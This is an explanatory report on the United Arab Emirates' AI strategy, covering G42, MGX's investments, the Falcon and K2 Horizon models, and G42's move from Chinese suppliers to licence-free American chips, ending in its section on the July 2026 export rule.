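# The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy, its Falcon models and its access to American chips

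## What is the UAE's AI strategy, and who carries it out?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Gulf coast of Arabia. Abu Dhabi, the largest, holds nearly all the oil and the presidency, while Dubai's economy depends mainly on trade, tourism and finance. Roughly eleven million people live in the country, most of them foreign workers. Since 2017 the federal government has had a plan to make the UAE a world leader in artificial intelligence (AI), and Abu Dhabi has funded the effort with its oil wealth. Abu Dhabi's institutions train their own models, of which the Falcon family is the best known, buy shares in AI companies abroad and build very large data centres at home. Those data centres need AI chips. The best ones come from American firms such as Nvidia, and the United States government controls their export. In 2024 G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, gave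 up its Chinese ties, and by July 2026 it could import American chips without an export licence, subject to conditions.

### Why an oil exporter wants AI

The UAE's official reason for pursuing AI is to prepare for life after oil. In 2024 the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, created an AI council for Abu Dhabi. The announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues law establishing Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, gave the prosperity of a "post-hydrocarbon economy" as one of the purposes. AI particularly appeals to a country that imports most of its workers, because it could raise output without adding people. It could also make the oil industry itself more productive. In the national plan, the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, officials estimated that 85 per cent of AI's gains in oil and gas would come from better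 performance and the rest from replacing labour.

The UAE's other motive is influence abroad. Under the plan, it hoped to license and export AI products and to promote its rules for the technology internationally. By the end of 2025, G42's board was describing the country as a "trusted bridge" in a global "intelligence economy", according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. The federation is too small to match the big powers in soldiers or consumers, but it can gain influence by hosting and financing technology they want.

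The UAE has the energy and money to build data centres. They use enormous amounts of electricity, which the country can generate cheaply from gas and sunlight, and they cost billions before they earn anything, which matters less to a state with large savings from oil. The UAE Government also pointed out that the state owns much of the commercial sector, so it can try out new systems in its own companies without persuading anyone else to go first. However, the country lacks the chips that data centres need.

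### The plan and its targets

The UAE launched its first AI strategy in October 2017, according to *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* on the government's portal. That year it appointed Omar Al Olama as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, the first minister in the world with that title. The Cabinet later approved the fuller version, which runs to 2031, as Gulf News reported in *Cabinet clears 10-year artificial intelligence strategy*. A ministry for AI, the digital economy and remote work followed in 2020.

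The 2031 plan's eight objectives cover the country's reputation as a place to do AI, the use of AI in priority industries, support for start-ups, better government services, training, research, data infrastructure and regulation. The priority industries are energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity. The plan was written before ChatGPT and is about adopting AI, and none of its objectives is to train large models or secure a supply of chips. The parts of Emirati policy that now attract foreign attention came later, from Abu Dhabi.

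The plan's main figure is "up to" 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) of extra growth. The UAE Government calculated it industry by industry, assuming as much automation as the technology of the day allowed, which would raise output by 26 per cent. Because it assumes maximum automation, the figure is an upper limit and a poor forecast. The same document includes an estimate by the consultancy PwC of 353 billion dirhams by 2030, or 13.6 per cent of GDP, based instead on yearly productivity growth. According to a note beside the figures, their similarity is close to coincidence. Rasheed, in *UAE puts AI at the core of future economy*, gives a different target, for AI to contribute 20 per cent of GDP by 2031. These numbers measure different things, and it would be hard to tell in 2031 whether the country had met any of them.

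The clearest published measure of the UAE's progress is how many people use AI. Microsoft estimates that 73.3 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the UAE used generative AI products in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share in the world. Singapore came second with 64.3 per cent, and the world average was 18.8 per cent, as reported in RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). Microsoft sells such products and owns part of G42, so it has an interest in the result, but a lead this large is probably real. The World Bank also placed the country in the top ten for use of ChatGPT, according to Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*. Both findings show that people in the UAE have taken up AI quickly, but not how much the economy has gained or whose AI people are using.

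The government's targets for its own use of AI have become much bolder. In the first half of 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of federal government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of actions on its own. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it. It is unclear how anyone will measure half of a government's operations, and officials judged on speed have a reason to overstate their progress. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2026) wants the emirate to have the world's first "AI-native government" by 2027, beginning with procurement and staffing.

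### What "sovereign AI" means

Emirati officials and companies often describe this strategy as sovereign AI. Here the term means a state's ability to build, run and govern AI under its own control, which has three separate parts. Control of models means having the trained systems and the people and data needed to change them. Control of data centres means deciding who may use the machines, for what, and under whose law. Control of chip supply means being able to get new and replacement processors without another government's consent.

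A state can have one of these without the others. A model that anyone may download can run on rented machines in another country, and a domestic data centre can contain only foreign chips running foreign software. Vendors tend to use the word "sovereignty" more narrowly. When G42 (2026) launched its Digital Embassies service at Davos, it defined sovereignty as full legal authority over data, systems and policies, wherever the infrastructure is. That definition suits a vendor selling to governments with no data centres, but it doesn't cover who can stop the next shipment of chips, which has been the hardest part for the UAE.

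### The institutions and the man at the centre

Abu Dhabi coordinates its part of the strategy through the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which Sheikh Mohamed created on 22 January 2024. The council is in charge of policy on research, infrastructure and investment, a much wider brief than the federal plan's. Sheikh Mohamed appointed his brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed (also spelt Tahnoon), who is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser, as chairman. The crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, became vice chairman.

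Tahnoun also chairs G42, which began in 2018 under his Royal Group. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, took a stake in 2020, followed by the American private equity firm Silver Lake with $800 million in 2021 and Microsoft with $1.5 billion in 2024. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* notes that G42 rarely discloses the figures behind investments in its shares, so outsiders cannot determine each owner's exact share. The board gives a better idea of who has influence. At the end of 2025, it included Brad Smith of Microsoft, Egon Durban of Silver Lake, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Jassem Al Zaabi and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. When Durban joined, Silver Lake identified Al Mubarak as the head of Mubadala and Al Zaabi as chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department.

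Four of the council's six founding members, including Tahnoun, thus sat on the board of the company with the most to gain from its decisions. The president reshuffled the council in February 2025, according to the law firm Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), but the UAE had never treated the overlap as a fault. The overlap speeds up negotiations, because a foreign government or company that wants a deal on chips, data centres or capital can settle all of it with one man. But the official responsible for judging a technology's security risks also chairs the business that buys it, and a foreign partner has to trust him in both roles.

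G42 works through subsidiaries, including Core42, its cloud computing arm, which it formed by merging G42 Cloud, the IT company Injazat and an AI unit named Inception. Inception later reappeared as a separate company and now trades as Inception42. Its head of marketing wrote in Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42* that the new name marked a move from research institute to "sovereign agentic AI deployer". G42 also holds a majority stake in Khazna, one of the region's largest data centre operators. The telecoms group e& agreed to sell its 40 per cent of Khazna for $2.2 billion, and MGX and Silver Lake then took minority stakes, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*.

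Falcon is developed outside this group of companies by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. The research council's secretary-general, Faisal Al Bannai, was a founding member of the AI council. Abu Dhabi also founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in 2019 to train specialists and do research. The university also plays a diplomatic role. It gave its first honorary doctorate to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as the president's website reported in *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). The institute and the university answer to the same ruler as G42, but they are public research bodies, while G42 is a company with American shareholders.

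### MGX and what money buys

MGX is the strategy's investment arm. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). The AI council announced it on 11 March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tahnoun chairs MGX. On 1 July 2026, MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion. The money came from investors in the Gulf, North America, Europe and Asia, and the fund had already invested in 14 companies, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026).

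Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) calls MGX a "sovereign wealth fund", while The National calls it a "private investment firm". Both labels are partly right. MGX is backed by state money and a state official, but it also raises outside capital. Gulf funds usually invest mostly government money, according to Bloomberg, as quoted by Reddy in the Abu Dhabi newspaper *Aletihad*. MGX aims to manage more than $100 billion and spend up to $10 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it*.

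In the first five months of 2026, MGX invested in three competing AI companies. It joined xAI's $20 billion round in January, co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February, co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March and joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. Investors valued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, an MGX spokesperson put MGX's unrealised gain on its stake at about $20 billion, based on one day's closing price. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026), which takes this figure from Bloomberg, also lists MGX stakes in SpaceX, which leases out computing capacity, in the data company Databricks and in the drug-design firm Isomorphic Labs.

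MGX buys data centers as well as shares in companies. It belongs to a partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others that set out to invest $30 billion in AI infrastructure, and in October 2025 the group agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, at a value of about $40 billion (The National, 2025). The purchase has since closed, and the buyers have committed another $5 billion to expansion. In France, MGX is developing up to 3 gigawatts of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the French AI company Mistral.

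The UAE invests in foreign AI companies as well as developing Falcon, partly because a leading laboratory is so expensive to run. OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, so the whole of MGX's fund would keep a laboratory of that size going for less than a year and a half. Spread over 14 companies, the same money buys a share of the profits from several of the leading developers, so the return depends less on which of them wins than it would if the UAE backed only its own laboratory. Investing probably also gives the UAE better access to the heads of American AI companies, who have good reason to take calls from a shareholder that brings billions to each round and has cheap power to offer. That benefit is hard to prove, since those companies might have come for the electricity alone.

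MGX's minority stake in Anthropic gives it a claim on profits, but not a copy of Claude or a say in where Anthropic offers it. Even owning a data centre may not let MGX decide who uses it, since Mistral has priority access to the computing capacity at the French site. MGX's foreign portfolio therefore does not directly secure any of the three parts of sovereign AI, though it will make the UAE richer if AI succeeds and may make its requests harder to refuse.

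### Foreign models in Emirati offices

The government's own use of AI follows the same pattern. On 2 November 2026 Altman met the crown prince in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi bodies. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) reprints the state news agency's report.

OpenAI's agreement with the Abu Dhabi government turns a set of policies and regulations into a form that software can read, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it. The first pilot already handles food imports, and Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, notes that officials still make the final decisions. This approach is much more cautious than the federal plan, which describes systems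 that act "without human intervention", and it is a more believable picture of an AI-run office in 2026.

*ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ADNOC, the state oil company, had signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42. ADNOC says it will be the first energy company to use Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to find investments and assess their risks. Mubadala is a founding partner of MGX, which owns part of OpenAI and part of its chief rival, so Mubadala may end up using OpenAI's models to assess OpenAI's competitors. Under a third agreement, lasting five years, Inception42 will help bring OpenAI's products to government, businesses and schools across the UAE. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), published a day after Stanciuc's article,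 said that funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in OpenAI's next financing round, of $20 billion to $30 billion.

The computing for the government pilot and for ADNOC takes place in data centres inside the UAE, which gives the state some control over where its data goes and which law applies to it. OpenAI still owns the models and can update, price or withdraw them as the contracts allow. The state news agency did not mention Falcon in its account of the four agreements.

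## How good are the Falcon models, and what do they give the UAE?

Falcon began as an attempt to build a general-purpose model like those OpenAI now supplies to Abu Dhabi's offices. Such a model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download the parameters, even if the training data and code stay private. TII has released most Falcon models this way since 2023, and for part of that year they were probably the best open models in the world.

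### The first series

TII's engineers started work on their software in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and began training in December. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes the three resulting models, which have 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. TII trained the largest, Falcon-180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens, more than in any other openly documented training run. The team believed it was one of the three best language models in the world, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large.

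That claim relied on standard tests of common sense and question answering, in which Falcon-180B nearly matched PaLM-2 Large. The team mainly tested the raw model, before the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, and warned that laboratories' testing methods differ too much for easy comparison. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how Falcon would have done as a chatbot. There is better evidence that Falcon ranked first among open models. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement says the 40-billion- and 180-billion-parameter versions topped the open-model leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models.

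### How TII cleaned the web

In 2023 most developers trained their models on web pages mixed with curated collections of books, research papers and conversations, because they thought web text alone was too low in quality. Those collections were far too small to supply 3.5 trillion tokens without repetition. TII instead tried to clean text from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, well enough to make it the main source of training data.

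The software first dropped pages from adult sites and pages with suspicious addresses. It then extracted each page's main text, leaving out menus and other clutter, and kept only the English documents, about 48 per cent of the total. Next, it used a set of rules to remove pages that were very repetitive, oddly long or short, or full of symbols, and to delete stray lines such as counts of "likes". That left 23 per cent. Finally, it removed documents that were nearly identical to others, and then passages that matched word for word. About 12 per cent of the archive remained, or roughly 5 trillion tokens, of which TII published 600 billion.

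To test the result, the team trained small models on different datasets. Models of the same size had the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives their average accuracy on language tasks when given no worked examples.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, a largely curated collection | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4, an older web collection | 55.7% | 59.6% |
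| TII's web text, barely filtered | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| TII's web text, filtered | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| TII's web text, filtered and without duplicates | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The fully cleaned web text beat The Pile by more than chance would easily explain. Its lead over C4 was too small to mean much, although C4 didn't contain enough text for models of Falcon's size. The team also replaced part of the web text with books, conversations or technical papers, but no mixture did significantly better, and results got worse when books or technical papers made up more than half of the text. The tests used small models and ordinary language tasks, and the team expected web text to be a poor source for programming. Even so, the finding was good news for a newcomer like TII, because it meant a laboratory could build a competitive model mostly from free material.

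The Falcon model that established the UAE's reputation in AI was not built for Arabic, the country's national language. Web text in English and other European languages made up 84 per cent of the final training mixture, and the published recipe lists no Arabic source.

### Training on rented chips

A common rule of thumb gives the computing that a training run needs. Each parameter takes about six arithmetic operations per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For Falcon-180B the sum is

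6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Almazrouei and colleagues report that training Falcon-180B took 43,500 petaflop-days of computing. A petaflop-day is a day's computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. OpenAI's GPT-3 was about as large but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, compared with Falcon-180B's 3.5 trillion, so Falcon-180B took roughly twelve times as much computing.

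TII trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. The UAE therefore controlled the model, but not the data centre or chips used to train it. Amazon or the American government could have stopped the training halfway, but neither could have taken back the finished parameters. A country with no chips of its own is most exposed during training.

TII's licences have become less standard over time. It released the 7- and 40-billion-parameter models under Apache 2.0, a widely used licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions. Falcon-180B came with a "responsible use" licence instead. The Falcon-H1 models followed in 2025 under what TII describes as a permissive licence based on Apache 2.0, which its *Falcon-H1* product page calls the TII Falcon License. Businesses can still build on these models, but they have to check TII's own terms first.

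### Why the newer Falcons are small

TII has since moved to much smaller models, with the Falcon-H1 series ranging from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. Hakim Hacid, TII's chief AI researcher, said in its *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* that TII had deliberately put efficiency ahead of scale in a later model in the family. Small models are cheaper to run and fit on ordinary machines. TII probably also had little choice, given how much the leading American laboratories were spending by then.

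Falcon-H1's design reduces the memory needed for long texts. Most language models use attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This requires keeping a record of every earlier token, so memory use grows with the text. With ordinary attention, Falcon-180B would have needed about 10 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. TII cut that to 335 megabytes by making parts of the model share their records, but memory use still grew with every token.

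A state-space component instead keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so a long text takes no more memory than a short one. But the summary loses detail, and a figure from page 3 may be gone by page 300.

Falcon-H1 has both components in every layer. They process the same input at the same time, and the layer then combines their outputs, according to an NVIDIA developer blog. TII can set the amount of each separately, so it can keep enough attention for exact recall and leave the rest to the less demanding state-space component. Memory use still grows with the length of the text, but more slowly, and the models can take in about 262,000 tokens at once. *Hymba* (2024) had already described a small model with the two components side by side. TII's own team had avoided state-space models in 2023 because nobody had proved them at scale.

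TII reported that the 34-billion-parameter model matched or beat open models twice its size, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. TII's most impressive result came in January 2026 from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes how Falcon-H1-7B was trained on 3.1 million examples, many with long reasoning written by other "teacher" models, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model scored 83.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 68.6 per cent on a programming test, which made it competitive with models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

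The team raised the AIME score to 96.7 per cent by having the model write many solutions in parallel, dropping the low-confidence ones and combining the rest. Falcon-H1R suits this method because its long solutions take up less memory. However, TII chose to compare it with small open models rather than the best available. Competition mathematics scores also overstate the general ability of small models, because the problems require little factual knowledge.

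The first stage of this training used 256 Nvidia H100 chips, a sixteenth as many as the older chips used to train Falcon-180B. A state that trains small models still depends on American chips, but it needs far fewer.

### Arabic and the Emirati dialect

In January 2026 TII released Arabic versions of Falcon-H1 with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. The largest scored 75.36 per cent on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, according to Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family*. The 7-billion-parameter model beat Qatar's Fanar and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM. On this basis, TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size* claims that Falcon understands Arabic better than any other model. That goes too far, because the American and Chinese rivals it names were over a year old and neither was a leading closed model.

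In October 2026, TII launched Falcon-Emirati, a model for the Arabic dialect that Emiratis speak. It has 7 billion parameters and builds on the Arabic Falcon-H1. TII trained it on original Emirati content, formal Arabic texts about Emirati culture and heritage, and synthetic text made with language resources for the dialect. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.83 per cent on Alyah, a test of the dialect, and beat every open model that TII tried. TII released two other models the same day, one that reads Arabic text in images and one that turns speech into text. The speech model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, beat a general model with 30 billion on Emirati speech.

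TII's Alyah test has 1,173 questions, drawn from native speakers, on greetings, idioms, manners and poetry. Alkaabi, Alzubaidi and colleagues introduced it in *Alyah* in January 2026, and *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) shows that Alkaabi and Alzubaidi also worked on the Falcon-Emirati model. Few other people could have written such a test, and nothing suggests that the team trained the model on the answers. But a team that knows what a test measures can tune a model to do well on it without cheating, so Falcon-Emirati's score on Alyah needs confirmation on a test written by another group.

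*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a benchmark from MBZUAI, tests models on conversations in formal Arabic and 13 national dialects. Leading global models picked the culturally appropriate reply about 95 per cent of the time but produced the right dialect only about half the time, and Emirati was among the hardest, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI*. The poor Emirati results may partly reflect measurement error, because the software that identified dialects tended to label the answers as general Gulf Arabic.

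If foreign models already understand Emirati customs but can't speak the dialect, a national model would be most useful for speaking it, but Alyah mainly tests understanding. Training on more dialect data may not be enough to teach a model to speak a dialect. When the MBZUAI researchers tried it, one model's score for Moroccan rose from 0.182 to 0.563, but Syrian answers kept drifting towards a general Levantine Arabic, as MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* explains.

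### K2 Horizon, Abu Dhabi's other family

The UAE's most capable home-grown model now belongs to the K2 Horizon family rather than the Falcon series. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released the family's six models, which have 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026. The largest uses only 23 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it needs much less computation than if it used them all. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, wanted to set a reference point for a "truly open model", according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Besides the parameters, the institute promised the training data, the code and copies of the models from different stages of training, so that others could repeat the work.

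Not all of this was available at launch. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a day later all six models had the Apache 2.0 licence, but the data and code for the largest had not been released. By November, *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) listed both as part of the release. Falcon has never been this open; TII published only a sample of its first dataset.

K2 Think, an earlier reasoning model that MBZUAI and G42 released in September 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Alibaba had no control over the finished model, but using a Chinese base was awkward for a sovereign AI project, especially after G42 had given up its Chinese ties. For K2 Horizon, the institute assembled its own corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which four of the six models share. Its data pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Such text usually comes from existing models, so training from scratch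 doesn't by itself end all reliance on other developers.

By the rule of thumb above, training a model with 23 billion active parameters on the whole corpus takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than for Falcon-180B. Since 2023, better methods and data have improved Abu Dhabi's models more than larger training runs have.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 on its Intelligence Index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). This is fast progress, and the score is independent, unlike most of Falcon's recent ones, but it doesn't put the UAE at the frontier. Xing compares K2 Horizon with strong open models of its own size, while the strongest open-weight models come from China and the best closed ones from the United States. OpenAI launched GPT-6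 Astra on the same day as K2 Horizon, and Cornelißen treats them as meeting different needs, with Astra suited to users who want the most capable AI and K2 to organisations that want to run a model themselves. Falcon is further behind, since its largest current general model has 34 billion parameters and dates from May 2025.

### Are national models worth building?

Faisal Al Bannai, who heads TII's parent council, argued at the launch of Falcon-Emirati that having AI capabilities at home gives the country the freedom to develop them and set its own priorities. But the UAE could also download a stronger Chinese or American open-weight model for free, run it on its own machines and adapt it to Emirati Arabic, and no supplier could switch it off. Independence from suppliers is therefore a reason to use open-weight models, but only a weak reason to train them from scratch.

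Training a model from scratch gives a state knowledge of what went into it and people who can build the next one. If foreign companies stopped giving their models away, the copies already in the UAE would keep working but would soon be out of date, while a country with its own team could keep building new ones. The UAE seems to have such a team. Hamza Alobeidli, who helped build the first Falcon models, also helped create Alyah in 2026, and TII has contributed the Falcon-H1 design to Nvidia's training software. These skills are the best argument for Falcon, and they cost little compared with the billions that MGX invests in foreign laboratories.

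The language argument is good for speech and dialect, because foreign companies have little commercial reason to serve about a million Emiratis. It is weaker for formal Arabic, and it hardly applies to K2 Horizon, whose model cards at launch listed English, plus Chinese for the smallest model. Abu Dhabi also duplicates its own work. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that MBZUAI and G42's Inception42 launched Jais 3, another model for Arabic dialects, within weeks of Falcon-Emirati. Competition between the two teams may improve both models, but it divides a small pool of researchers and dialect data.

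There is little evidence that people use Falcon. In 2023 TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, agreed to pilot the models through AI71, a company set up to sell products based on them. Researchers elsewhere study the small versions. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), for instance, switches off parts of Falcon-H1-0.5B to see which ones matter, and *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) uses two Falcon models to study ways of generating text faster. These studies contribute to science, but they don't show that Falcon is used to run public services. Abu Dhabi's own offices should be TII's easiest customers, but they have signed with OpenAI for checking permits and managing investments.

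## How did G42 move from Chinese suppliers to licence-free American chips?

The data centres that run OpenAI's models in the UAE need American chips, but in 2023 G42's links to China put its access to them in doubt. Huawei, a Chinese technology company on an American trade blacklist, had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centres. G42 also had ties to the Chinese genetics company BGI, did AI research with Chinese partners and owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, according to Fortune (2023). American officials feared that China could use G42 to get advanced AI technology and American citizens' genetic data.

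G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, replied that the company handled data carefully and let nothing sensitive leak. But in December 2023 he told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware and buy from American suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. He added that Chinese companies were not the leaders in AI.

### The letter from Congress

A month later, on 3 January 2024, the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to investigate G42. His committee, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the letter with a summary as *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). Gallagher wanted the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 related companies to its Entity List. American firms need a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on that list, so a listing could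 have cut G42 off from Nvidia and Microsoft. He asked Raimondo to explain in writing, by 2 February, any decision to leave a company off.

Gallagher argued that American hardware and software sold to G42 might reach its Chinese affiliates, and that Huawei could use G42's cloud to get round export controls. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also linked Peng Xiao to DarkMatter, an Emirati maker of surveillance tools, and raised concerns about MBZUAI's work with Chinese universities. Much of this evidence concerned personal and working relationships, and the letter gave no example of G42 passing a controlled chip to China.

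G42 responded by selling its stakes in Chinese companies. Gallagher had welcomed the news by 10 February, Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported, but G42 didn't immediately comment. The letter probably sped up a decision that G42 had already made. Bloomberg later reported that the company had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back in China, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024).

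### Microsoft's investment

G42 received its first big reward on 16 April 2024, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake. Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, which Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers. G42 reportedly agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI infrastructure, and it moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The Financial Times reported that the investment had required negotiations with the Biden administration.

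The deal came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", according to PR Newswire's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 to Accelerate AI Development* (2024). In it, Microsoft and G42 gave both governments binding assurances that they would apply "world-class best practices" for secure and trustworthy AI (TechAfrica News, 2024). TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the agreement also let Microsoft audit how G42 used its technology. This gave Washington an inspector with staff and technical access, but Microsoft also owned part of G42 and wanted it to grow.

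### Was the break with China real?

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an investment firm also based in Abu Dhabi, had taken over G42's China fund. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats critical of the chip deals, treats the transfer as an attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing. Three days after Bloomberg's story, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Republican chairmen of two House committees asked the Biden administration for a classified briefing on G42 because they were still concerned about protecting sensitive technology.

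The transfer took the Chinese stakes off G42's books but left them in Abu Dhabi, so it did little to distance the emirate from China. That matters less for chip security, since a shareholding in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Removing Huawei's equipment dealt with the security risk more directly, and G42 had a strong commercial reason to complete the removal once Microsoft could check that it had.

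A more serious allegation surfaced in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies under President Biden had concluded that technology from the UAE helped China upgrade its missiles. The Senate Democrats describe it as American technology that G42 supplied, but the newspaper called it "UAE technology" in its headline. Only the Democrats' version would show that G42 had misused American exports. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had cut its Chinese ties, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks. G42 seems to have stopped relying on Chinese hardware suppliers, but it did not give up Chinese technology altogether, since K2 Think is built on an Alibaba model.

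### From a cap on chips to a deal

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the "AI Diffusion Rule", which limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to JD Supra. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy without limit, countries of concern could buy nothing, and everyone else, including the UAE, had a cap.

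The rule never took practical effect because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and allied governments had protested against the rule. The UAE was therefore one of several countries that wanted it gone.

After the cap was lifted, the UAE could hope for far more chips, but each export still needed a licence. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups and continued to require chip licences for three of them. One was D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology and included the UAE.

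The two governments agreed on a framework that same week, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year over the five years under discussion, of which G42 would get 20 per cent. In return, the UAE promised to match its projects at home with investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. MGX's purchase of Aligned Data Centers is presumably the kind of investment both sides had in mind. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy.

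The chips were slow to follow, and in June 2025 Reuters' sources described the deal for the Abu Dhabi data centre campus as far from final. The Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips only on 19 November 2025. That was about a third of the company's yearly share under the framework. By February 2026 G42 had made another concession, agreeing to build a system that would let American officials check who was using its data centres.

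### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case licences with a list of approved buyers. It published the terms in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It also moved the UAE out of country group D:4 and a similar group for chemical and biological weapons concerns, and into A:5, whose members get some of the easiest terms in American export law.

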